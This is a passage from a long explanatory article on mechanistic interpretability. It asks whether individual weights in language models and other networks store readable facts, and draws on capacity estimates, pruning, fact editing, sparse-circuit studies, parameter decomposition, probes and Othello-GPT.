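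They added up the learned bits, including those for people's names, and divided by the number of weights. When each fact was presented 1,000 times during training, models with between one million and 500 million weights reached about 2 bits per weight, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 presentations, the models reached about 1 bit per weight. The number of weights listed for each attribute in the table assumes 2 bits per weight.

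| Attribute | Possible values | Bits | Weights at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| gender | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| major | 100 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| birth city | 200 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| employer | 263 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| university | 300 | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| birth date | 67,200 | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| all six | | 47.6 | 23.8 |

So a typical fact about one of these people needs about four weights, which suggests that no single weight stores it. The number depends on the set-up. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings and found about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, storing a person's facts would take 13 weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines these two estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only 0.78 bits per weight for another family of transformers that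 memorised random labels, and at that rate a person's facts would take 61 weights. All these models are also much smaller than today's leading ones.

Still, the count is good evidence against each fact having its own unit. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, with vectors of 768 numbers, an ordinary unit has 768 incoming and 768 outgoing weights, or 1,536 in total, while a fact needs about four. Garcia and colleagues also object that theories in which individual units store facts cannot account for how much language models hold.

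An average of 2 bits per weight doesn't show how much a particular weight contributes. Every weight could contribute 2 bits, or half could contribute 4 and the rest nothing. Networks can also use the same weights for several pieces of information even when they have space to spare. Network A had 68 weights and 5 biases to store 16 yes-or-no answers, about 0.2 bits for each number, and Ramsey and colleagues still found the information spread throughout.

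The bits may not divide up among the facts either. Suppose two birds, Reddy and Opus, each have an even chance of being able to fly, and a memory stores a single bit, which is 1 if exactly one of them can. That bit doesn't help in guessing whether Reddy can fly or whether Opus can, but it halves the possibilities for the pair. Morris and colleagues prove more generally that the amounts a model has memorised about separate, independent items can add up to less than it has memorised about all of them together. The bit in this example can be put into words, as "exactly one of them flies", but someone who tested for facts about individual birds would not find it.

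A total can also mislead, because measured bits per weight can fall without the facts being lost. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) trained language models in which most weights could take only three values. Late in training, the measured knowledge of the larger models fell to a fraction of its peak. In the models they examined closely, which had 25 million weights, the entire rise in error was on the month of birth, which the models had never predicted better than chance. Some weights in the output layer had grown until the models gave high probability to wrong months. The penalty for this cancelled most of the credit for other facts, even though the models' other predictions had hardly changed.

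These counts are also hard to apply to a statement like "typical birds fly". Allen-Zhu and Li chose their facts at random, as Morris and colleagues did with their strings, so that learning one item would not help with the next. But a generalisation is useful because it applies to new cases. It may take only a few weights and give the answer for thousands of species, so the number of weights needed for an arbitrary fact is a poor guide to the number needed for a generalisation, the kind of statement that seemed to suit weights best.

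### Rescaling a unit

A different objection needs no experiments. One can multiply all of a ReLU unit's incoming weights and its bias by any positive number, and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, without changing what the network does. For example, a unit with no bias, one incoming weight of 2 and one outgoing weight of 3 turns an input of 5 into 10 and then 30. With weights of 6 and 1, the result is still 30. Both versions multiply positive inputs by 6 and give 0 for all others, so they agree on every input.

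So a network's behaviour does not determine the size of any one of these weights. If a weight of 2 meant "birds often fly" and a weight of 6 meant "birds nearly always fly", two networks could contain different claims about birds and still give the same answer to every question.

The obvious reply is that the statement belongs to the incoming and outgoing weights together. Their product is 6 in both versions. Rescaling also preserves the ratios between a unit's incoming weights. In the toy unit for flying, the penguin weight is always −2 times the bird weight, so "being a penguin counts against flying twice as much as being a bird counts for it" still holds. The signs stay the same too, because the multiplier has to be positive.

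This reply must be modified for current language models, many of which use gated units. A gated unit computes two weighted sums, applies its fixed function to only one of them, and multiplies the results. Reversing the sign of every weight in the sum that skips the function, and of every outgoing weight, leaves the network's output unchanged, so even the sign of one of these weights means nothing on its own. GPT-2 uses a smooth function in place of ReLU, and rescaling does change the output of its units, so the point about rescaling doesn't apply to them.

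ReLU also rules out rotations like the one that changed every weight in the triangle of penguin, violin and Tuesday without changing its output. Suppose two hidden units have sums of 1 and −1, and each applies a ReLU, giving activations of 1 and 0. If the sums are first rotated by 45 degrees, they become 1.41 and 0, which ReLU doesn't change. Rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, so the network behaves differently. Because ReLU works on each unit separately, the units are real parts of the network in a way that the axes of the triangle were not. In general, one can rescale or reorder the units, but not mix them.

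However, in a transformer every weight of a unit connects it to the residual stream, a vector whose axes are nearly as arbitrary as the triangle's. Engineers can rotate that vector and adjust all the weights that read from it or write to it without changing any output, provided they handle the steps that normalise its length carefully. The rotation changes a unit's individual incoming weights but not the direction in the residual stream to which the unit responds. If a statement belongs to anything here, it is to all of a unit's incoming weights as a whole, together with what the unit sends on.

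### Removing weights

Engineers routinely prune networks by setting some of the weights to zero, which ought to do harm if every weight carries something. In 2023 Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh reported that their method, SparseGPT, could remove at least half the weights from language models with more than 100 billion weights, without retraining and with little loss of accuracy. Researchers have since trained networks in which most weights are zero from the start, including the ones that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used to test single weights.

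Pruning is strong evidence that a network doesn't need all its weights, but weaker evidence that the removed weights carried no information. Two weights may do the same job, so that either can be removed but not both. A weight of zero can also carry information. In a network that predicts whether an animal flies, the weight on the input "brown" should be zero if colour makes no difference, and changing it from 0.01 to zero hardly removes that information.

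"Little loss" usually refers to an average over ordinary text, which can hide the loss of rare facts. If removing a weight destroys a fact that matters once in 100,000 words, and raises the error there by 5, the average error rises by 0.00005, which is too little to notice. Paudel and Sheshappanavar found something similar when they restricted the values of weights instead of removing them. Their standard measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. In a model with ten million weights, allowing only three values for most of them raised perplexity by a factor of just 1.4, but the model had learned less than a quarter as many bits about the invented people as one with 16-bit weights.

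Bit counts support the same conclusion. If a network that stores 2 bits per weight lost half its weights, it would have to store 4 bits per remaining weight to keep everything it knew, almost twice the highest figure Allen-Zhu and Li found in any model. So when pruning barely lowers a network's test score, the network probably either had unused capacity or lost knowledge that the test didn't cover.

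Weights that go unused on most inputs can also be valuable. Allen-Zhu and Li tested "mixture-of-experts" models, which divide many of their weights into groups and use only some of them for each token. A model with 32 groups used under 9% of its weights for each token, yet an ordinary model's capacity to store knowledge was only 1.3 times as large.

### Editing a fact

The best evidence that facts have locations comes from experiments that find a fact and change it. Chalmers describes the best-known of these, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They gave GPT-J, an open language model with six billion weights, the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it answered "Paris". They then corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" at the input, so that the model no longer gave that answer, and restored the original activations in one place at a time. "Paris" came back when they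 restored the activations at the final token in the last layer, as one would expect, or certain activations in the middle of the network.

Next they altered the weights of a middle layer so that the model would answer "Rome". The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the Eiffel Tower to fly to Rome, so the change went beyond one sentence. But it was fragile. The model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower, whereas someone who believes that the tower is in Rome would normally be able to use the belief in both directions. The model also handled "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately, as if it were storing facts about words.

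The link between finding a fact and editing it turned out to be weak. Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that the layers picked out by this kind of tracing were no guide to the layers where edits worked best. It is easy to see how this could happen in the sparrow example. To make the sparrow swim instead of fly, one adds the difference between the two answers, multiplied by the sparrow's key:

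$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ -1.2 & -1.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now suppose a second layer reads the same key and adds its output to the first layer's, as layers in a transformer do. If we put the correction in the second layer, which has never stored anything about sparrows, the total still comes out as "swims". A successful edit therefore shows that the edited layer can change the answer, but the original fact may be stored elsewhere.

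Facts also don't have to be stored in the layers of ordinary units, which most editing methods target. Allen-Zhu and Li removed those layers, leaving only attention, and the models still stored about 2 bits per weight after 1,000 presentations of each fact. With 100 presentations, their capacity was lower by a factor of more than 1.5.

Even if tracing did find the right layer, it would still be far from finding a single weight, since one layer of ordinary units in GPT-J has more than 100 million. The edit by Meng and colleagues, much like the sparrow correction, multiplies one column of numbers by one row, and so changes nearly every weight in a large matrix by a small amount. Garcia and colleagues found that leading methods of this sort do badly when there are many facts to change. When a tenth of the facts were edited, the score for changing the right ones and leaving the others alone fell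 to as little as 30%. Their own method, so far only a proof of concept, scored nearly perfectly, but it replaces the whole layer.

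## What have researchers found when they tried to read single weights?

Researchers first claimed to read algorithms off weights in image classifiers. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues described a unit that responds to cars and takes input from units for windows, car bodies and wheels. Each connection between two units has a separate weight for each position in a small patch of the image, so its weights form a small map. The weights from the window unit were positive at the top of the map and negative at the bottom, and those from the wheel unit were the reverse. Together, these weights can be read as "cars have windows above and wheels below".

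The weights were harder to read one layer later, where the network spread the car signal over units that mostly responded to dogs. In language models, units that respond to a single concept are rare. Researchers have since either trained networks whose weights are easier to read or looked for readable structures larger than a single weight in ordinary networks.

### Networks with few connections

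Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code in the usual way, except that after every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until the sparsest models had only about one in a thousand left. Each unit in such a model has only a few inputs, so spreading one concept over many units would take more connections than the model has.

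To see whether this helped, they wrote 20 small tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it, called a circuit. They gave every unit and every channel (one of the numbers in a vector such as the residual stream) an on-off switch, then trained the switches to keep the error on the task low with as few parts on as possible. Any part that was off stayed frozen at its average activation.

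In ordinary, or dense, models, nearly every weight is nonzero. The circuits in sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models that predicted code equally well. When Gao and colleagues froze the circuit for a task and left the rest of the model running, performance on that task collapsed.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 weights. Suppose the text so far is a line of code that opens a quote with a single quotation mark.

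1. At the opening mark, the first layer of units writes two numbers into the residual stream. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it works as a detector. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head gives each earlier token a score based on the detector, so nearly all of its attention goes to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second number from the opening mark to the current position.
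4. A positive number there raises the score of a double mark as the next token, and a negative number raises the score of a single mark.

If the second number is −1 at the opening mark, the head copies −1 to the end of the text, and the model chooses the single mark. Each weight on this path has an obvious function. For example, the weight that connects the detector to the attention scores makes the head attend to the place where the quotation began.

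A weight's job depends on what the parts it connects stand for, and those parts may stand for something else in other text. The four main parts of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. When Gao and colleagues checked their labels for the parts on ordinary code, some parts kept the same meaning everywhere and others did not.

A second circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. One channel is active at every opening bracket. An attention head averages that channel over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Gao and colleagues call this average the list's depth, but it also depends on length. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over ten tokens but 0.05 over 40. They therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested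 lists, and it did, as did dense models of similar ability. They could also make it close a flat list twice by putting unmatched brackets in a comment beforehand. "Depth of nesting" is therefore a readable but unfaithful description, whereas "the share of tokens so far that are opening brackets" is also short and, at least on these tests, faithful.

Results like these take a lot of time and computation. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and they have proved hard to keep readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In a later post, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the absence of interference weights a big advantage of the method, but the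 computation needed for training "terrible".

Gao and colleagues have begun using sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with translators between the two sets of activations at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second attempt, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well.

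A more serious worry is that the circuits may not reflect how the model works. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the same search found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The circuit needed about 30 parts to get over 95% of these right, compared with roughly ten for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". The model had never learned the nonsense rule, so the search must have assembled the circuit from parts the model used for other things.

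Another of Drori's tests used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun has to match the first name. The search used only sentences in which the two names differed in gender, so a circuit could solve them either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the full model got 81% of the sentences right, so it can't have been relying on the second name. But many of the circuits got nearly all of these sentences wrong. Drori attributes this to the search rather than the sparse training, because switching off most of a model at once can give the remaining parts roles they don't normally have.

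### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test of single weights avoids this problem because it leaves the rest of the model running. It also covers every kind of text the model was trained on, whereas a circuit explains one task.

For each weight, they showed the rule-writing language model the positions that accounted for 90% of the total shift in predictions when the weight was switched off. The model proposed up to 100 rules, each a few lines of Python that could check the current token and its neighbours up to eight places away.

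They scored a rule by how much of the weight's effect it accounts for:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rule}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{full}}$ is the model's average error with the weight in place, $L_{\text{removed}}$ is the error without it, and $L_{\text{rule}}$ is the error when the weight is on only where the rule applies. If these are 2.3400, 2.3404 and 2.3401, the rule recovers 75% of the weight's effect. To count as interpretable, a weight needed a rule that recovered at least 75% of its effect and whose opposite recovered at most 25%.

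A random rule is unlikely to pass, because if it picked half of all positions, it and its opposite would each recover about half the effect. But the best of 100 candidates will usually score well partly by luck, so the winning rule also had to pass on new text.

They applied the test to four models. One was the sparse Python model from Gao and colleagues, and two were Drori's story models, a sparse one and a dense one with the same architecture. The fourth was Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on a broad mix of text. These are some of the rules:

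| Model | The weight matters when the token is | Recovery | Recovery of the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | *import* or *from* | 100% | 0% |
| Sparse, stories | "as" | 122% | −22% |
| Sparse, stories | "would" or "could" | 27% | 73% |
| Dense, stories | a comma, or another token on a short list | 96% | 10% |
| Pythia-70m | a backslash, brace, full stop, quotation mark or comma | 79% | 19% |

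The weight in the third row fails because most of its effect is somewhere other than at "would" and "could". The recovery above 100% in the second row is correct. It means the model does better with the weight on only at "as" than with it on everywhere. So the weight helps at "as" and does slight harm elsewhere, and a complete description would have to include the harm.

Between 12% and 31% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had a single rule that passed. Almost none did in the dense models once Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim required the score to hold up across different samples of new text. The dense weights in the table show why that requirement matters. With only a single check on new text, a few percent of the weights in the dense models had passed. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference version of the study, reports 5–9% for dense models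 and 17–35% for sparse ones.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored the readability of every weight on ten separate samples of text to measure how much the scores depended on the sample. After they allowed for differences between samples, 85–90% of the variation in scores between weights remained in the sparse models, compared with 47% in Pythia. About half of the apparent differences in readability between Pythia's weights therefore came from the choice of text.

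The difference between sparse and dense models is more reliable than the percentages. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim replaced the language model that wrote the rules, the share of weights that passed changed by up to 30 percentage points, about as much as the highest share they reported. Stronger language models found rules for more weights. But the four models they studied stayed in the same order with every rule-writing language model and at every passing score they tried.

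The result also depends on what information a rule can use. One weight in the Python model lowers the probability of a closing quotation mark while a quotation is still open. The best rule using only the current token scored −0.98, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.75 is a pass, so a test limited to such rules would have classed the weight as unreadable. The low score is unsurprising, since a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a quotation. The best rule that could also use up to eight earlier tokens scored 0.83.

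Most of the rules are very simple. They typically depend on whether the current token is on a short list, is a digit, or is a fragment of a word. A few also depend on the word before or after, for instance whether it ended in "-ed". Hardly any depend on anything more than two or three tokens away, and none track something through a whole passage, such as the subject of a sentence.

### What the other weights look like

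At least two thirds of the nonzero weights in the sparse models have no rule that passes. Many of these weights do almost nothing by themselves. Removing a single weight changed the error by anywhere from about 0.001 to less than 0.000001, and the smallest effects can't be distinguished from numerical rounding. In one unit of the sparse story model, 66 of the 86 nonzero incoming weights were too weak to analyse.

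Other weights may have a clear role that a short piece of Python can't describe. Checking for the word "said" is easy, but checking whether a phrase refers to a person is much harder. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore regard their percentages as a lower bound on what their method could find. They also point out that a weight of zero is trivial to interpret, since it means that two parts are not connected. Counting zeros would make nearly all of a sparse model readable, but would reveal very little about what the model has learned.

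The percentages also overstate in one respect how well the weights are understood, because a rule gives only the "if" part of a statement. Completing it requires knowing what the weight does, which is easiest to determine when the weight feeds into a unit whose role is clear.

The sparse story model has such a unit, which responds to verbs of speech such as "said" and "whispered". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined its 20 strongest incoming weights. Six positive ones matter at verbs like "roared" and "called". Three negative ones matter at words like "thought" and "believed", and one more is tied to "would" and "could". Another seven matter at commas and full stops, and the last three have narrower triggers, including the word "as". The negative weights, which can be read as "thinking is not speaking", are particularly informative because they work as the penguin weight did in the toy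 unit for flying.

So a single label for a unit can hide several statements. Another example is a unit in the Python model that responds to numbers. It has nine nonzero incoming weights, with separate ones for numbers of one, two and three digits. "Detects digits" is a fair summary of the unit, but it leaves out that the model uses different weights for 7 and 700.

### Important weights without a message

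Among the weights that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested, those with larger effects were more likely to have a readable rule, but the most important single weights found so far do not fit this pattern.

In 2024 Mengxia Yu and colleagues reported that removing a single one of the roughly seven billion weights in Llama-7B, a language model, destroyed its ability to write text. The model's perplexity rose about a thousandfold, and it did no better than guessing on multiple-choice tests. Yu's team called such weights "super weights". Removing thousands of other unusually large weights did far less harm.

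A super weight sits in an early layer and produces one enormous activation, which later layers pass along. Without it, the model gives too much probability to common words like "the". The weight can be accurately described as keeping a certain activation very large, but that description is about the network's internal workings rather than the world. Removing a super weight does damage at nearly every position, so the weight would probably also fail Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test, which rejects any rule that applies to more than half of all positions.

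By contrast, the weight for *import* and *from* follows an almost perfect rule, but removing it raises the model's error by only 0.0004. A weight's importance is therefore a poor guide to its meaning. Even a weight whose removal wrecks the model may act more like a computer's power supply, which every program needs but which doesn't determine what any program does.

### Statements made of many weights

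In dense networks, where single weights have almost no readable rules, a readable rule may belong to a pattern of several weights. Micah Adler, Dan Alistarh and Nir Shavit proposed one such pattern, called feature channel coding, in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025). In their theory, a network that has to recognise "a bird that swims" assigns a set of hidden units to this combination, and both "bird" and "swims" have positive weights into every unit in the set. If the weights are 1 and each unit has a bias of −1, the units are active only when both inputs are on.

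The same units can also belong to the sets for other combinations. A positive weight from "bird" into one of them might be part of "a bird that swims" or "a bird that sings", and one can't tell which from that weight alone. But if "bird" and "swims" both have positive weights into the same group of units, that shared pattern identifies the combination. Adler and colleagues used the signs of the weights to fully explain several small trained networks without looking at any activations. Their networks computed simple logical formulas, so the meanings of the inputs were known from the start.

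Parameter decomposition looks for patterns without being told what the inputs mean. The first version of the method, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, was too slow for real language models. Bushnaq and colleagues reached a small one in May 2026 by breaking every matrix into components of the simplest possible kind:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each component is a rank-one matrix, which is a column of numbers $u_c$ multiplied by a row $v_c$, like the sparrow and penguin facts in the memory with four weights. The row determines what the component responds to, and the column determines what it adds to the output. $\Delta$ is whatever the components don't capture, and training keeps it small.

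A matrix can be written as a sum like this in infinitely many ways, so the method needs a test of which components the network really uses. The basic test is to switch a component off and see whether the output changes. But suppose one component raises the score of "her" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Switching off both changes nothing, so it could look as if the network uses neither. A stricter test prevents this mistake by requiring the output to stay the same under every combination of removals, including partial ones. Switching off only one of the pair changes the score by 5, so both count as needed.

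No one can try every combination of thousands of components. Earlier work tried random combinations, which may miss the few that damage the output. Bushnaq and colleagues added an adversary, an optimisation procedure that searches for the combination that changes the output most. Training then adjusts the components until the combinations the adversary finds change the output fairly little.

In their four-layer model, the method found about 10,000 components in use, of which the model needed 205 on average at each token. Many had readable descriptions. One responds to the word "it", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". A third responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but it usually affects the output only after words like "there" or "it", as in "there is a problem". The researchers could not make sense of every component, such as one that was active in both text about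 women and scientific writing.

The decomposition is only partly faithful. With only the needed components switched on, the model's error rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The output was also stable only when the adversary's search was short. A search of 20 steps moved the model's predictions by 0.83 on a standard measure of difference, while one of 160 steps moved them by 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a decomposition need not withstand an unlimited search, since a strong enough adversary could exploit random noise to make even a correct explanation fail.

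### Six components or 150

The prompt "The princess lost" illustrates how much the adversary changes the explanation. The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the components behind this prediction twice, first with all the other components turned off and then with an adversary controlling them.

| Components in the explanation | Probability of "her" with all others off | Probability with an adversary in control of the others |
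|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The explanation with six components is easy to follow. Four of them carry the information that a princess is female forward to the next word, and two respond to "lost" and make a pronoun like "her" more likely. These six alone give the right answer a higher probability than the whole model does. But the adversary can completely ruin the prediction, because the explanation leaves out everything that normally makes other words less likely. Even the larger explanation is incomplete, and Bushnaq and colleagues didn't try to interpret all 150 of its components.

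They also ran the sentence with "prince" and "his", and again found a set of six components. When they gave the model "princess" but used only those six components, it output "his". They suggest that the model uses male pronouns by default unless something contradicts them. If they are right, the model has learned a generalisation with an exception, like "birds fly, but penguins don't", and the exception has its own components.

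Bushnaq and colleagues then tried to change the model by editing a single component. They chose one that is active at the start of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley face, and mostly inactive when a colon appears elsewhere. They kept its row, so it would respond to the same inputs, and replaced its column with one that strongly raises the score of the letter "o". The edited model produced surprised-looking emoticons.

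The researchers predicted the effect of the change before making it, which is good evidence that they understood what the component does. But they picked the task because the model seemed to have a few components that dealt only with emoticons. They also compared their manual edit with an ordinary method that trains a small addition to the same matrix. After training on 947 examples, the addition changed emoticons with fewer side effects than the manual edit. After ten examples, it had fewer side effects close to the emoticons but more in the rest of the text.

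The edit shows that being able to read a component doesn't make its individual weights readable. The matrix has 768 rows and 3,072 columns, so changing one component can slightly alter all 2.4 million weights, each of which also belongs to many other components. Some components, like super weights, carry no message. Removing one in the last attention layer nearly destroyed the bracket predictions that Bushnaq and colleagues were studying, but they think the component mainly keeps activations at their usual size.

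### Tying components to activations

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, doubt that weights and final outputs are enough to pick out the right components in a large model. Their method, published in September, learns the components together with features in the activations. It pairs each component with a feature, and the component is on exactly when that feature is active. The components that are on must together reproduce the output of the matrix they come from, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers.

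Researchers tested readability by showing a language model four pieces of text on which a component was active and one that belonged to a different component. The model had to find the odd one out, and random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | Cao and colleagues' method | Bushnaq and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% |

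Qwen-3-8B has more than a hundred times as many weights as the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, but each row of the table covers only one matrix. Cao and colleagues ran both methods themselves, and Bushnaq and colleagues had designed theirs to decompose a whole model. An existing technique that replaces a matrix with a set of learned features did about as well on Qwen, at 60%, but much worse on Gemma.

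Removing chosen components from the Qwen matrix was 6.7 times as selective for the intended feature as removing random ones. But by the researchers' measure, the intended feature still changed only about a twentieth as much as the features they meant to leave alone.

The new method gains readability by giving up two requirements meant to make its components faithful. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirements that the components add up to the original weights and that unneeded ones be removable in any combination, after finding that these had mixed or harmful effects on their scores. But a test of guessing which texts belong together can't detect whether an explanation has left out half the computation.

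Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components, which let them follow information from one matrix to the next. In one layer, a component that responds to NBC, ABC and Fox feeds strongly into another that is active in news of all kinds. The second component in turn strengthens features for newspapers and tabloids. The connection between the two components roughly means "NBC and Fox have to do with news". People can read this claim about the world even though nobody trained the model to be readable, but it takes thousands of weights to express.

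## What do probes and labelled neurons show?

Training without labels produced the components and sparse weights described so far, and researchers then had to work out what each one meant. Other methods start from a concept people already have and look for it in the network. The most common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a human label from a network's activations.

A linear probe gives each activation a weight and adds up the results. For a yes-or-no label the formula is

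$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the vector of activations, $w$ and $b$ are numbers the probe learns, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and $p$ is the probability of "yes". Take again the two units that represent "penguin" as (0.7, 0.7) and "violin" as (0.7, −0.7). A penguin probe with $w$ = (10, 10) and $b$ = −7 gets a sum of 7 for the penguin and −7 for the violin, so its probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001.

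As with the chatbot's refusals, high accuracy shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. For example, if every later weight on the second unit is zero, the rest of the network can't distinguish a penguin from a violin.

### Control tasks and interventions

The probe may also have learned the task by itself. If the activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. Then they gave every word a random tag, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. A probe can learn the random tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The gap between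 the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes predicted the real tags about equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have memorised most of them. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer, which would help a probe memorise their tags.

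Under that explanation, success on random tags depends partly on the activations, which weakens the check. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a probe that scored 74% on random tags. It was the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, which penalises a probe that has to memorise a lot.

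Researchers still use control tasks, and now design them around the shortcuts a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers copy them into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so position still helps predict the labels but nothing else about the states does. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

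Neither kind of control shows that the network uses what the probe reads. To test that, researchers change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes to match. Deleting the direction is a less conclusive test than it seems, as the full title of *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns. As with pruned weights, the network may have a second copy that does the same job. A new probe trained after the deletion would find that copy.

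### Black and white, or mine and yours

The best-known work combining probes and interventions is on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A move can therefore change the colour of discs placed much earlier.

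Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of tile names such as "C4", with no rules or description of the board, and had to predict the next tile. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memory can't explain this, because a second model did almost as well on ordinary games (0.02%) even though its training data excluded every game that began with a particular one of the four possible first moves.

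Li and colleagues then used probes to look for the board in the activations, predicting whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%, not much better than their 27% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board was nonlinear "in an essential way".

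Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same model and changed only the labels, from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with the new labels, compared with at most 75% with the old ones.

A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Colour depends on whose disc it is and whose turn it is:

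| To move | The disc is | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| black | mine | black |
| white | yours | black |
| black | yours | white |
| white | mine | white |

Suppose the activations contain a number $m$, which is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and a number $t$, which is 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when $m$ and $t$ are equal and white when they differ. A linear probe for black computes $am + bt + c$, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two possible results for black discs, $a + b + c$ and $-a - b + c$, add up to $2c$, so $c$ must be positive. The two for white discs, $a - b + c$ and $-a + b + c$, also add up to $2c$, so $c$ must be negative. No linear probe can therefore separate black discs from white ones using $m$ and $t$. It can still recognise empty tiles, and since about half the tiles are empty on average over a game,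 a probe that recognised them all and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 75% of the time. A hidden layer can combine $m$ and $t$, so the nonlinear probes were probably converting "mine" and "yours" into black and white, which the network did not need to do.

Both groups confirmed their readings by changing the activations to represent a different state for one tile, then comparing the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Li and colleagues had to adjust the activations step by step until their nonlinear probe gave the new answer. This cut the average number of wrong or missing moves from 2.68 to 0.12, and it worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues only had to add the direction for "mine" or "yours", and their average was 0.10. The model does use a representation of the board, as Li and colleagues claimed,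 but the representation is linear rather than nonlinear.

Knowing the directions made it possible to read some of the weights. The weights of the first attention layer turn each move already played into a vector that points roughly opposite to the "empty" direction for that tile (the average cosine similarity is −0.86, where −1 means exactly opposite). These weights encode the rule "a tile that someone has played on is not empty". As with the components in language models, the rule is encoded in a pattern of many weights.

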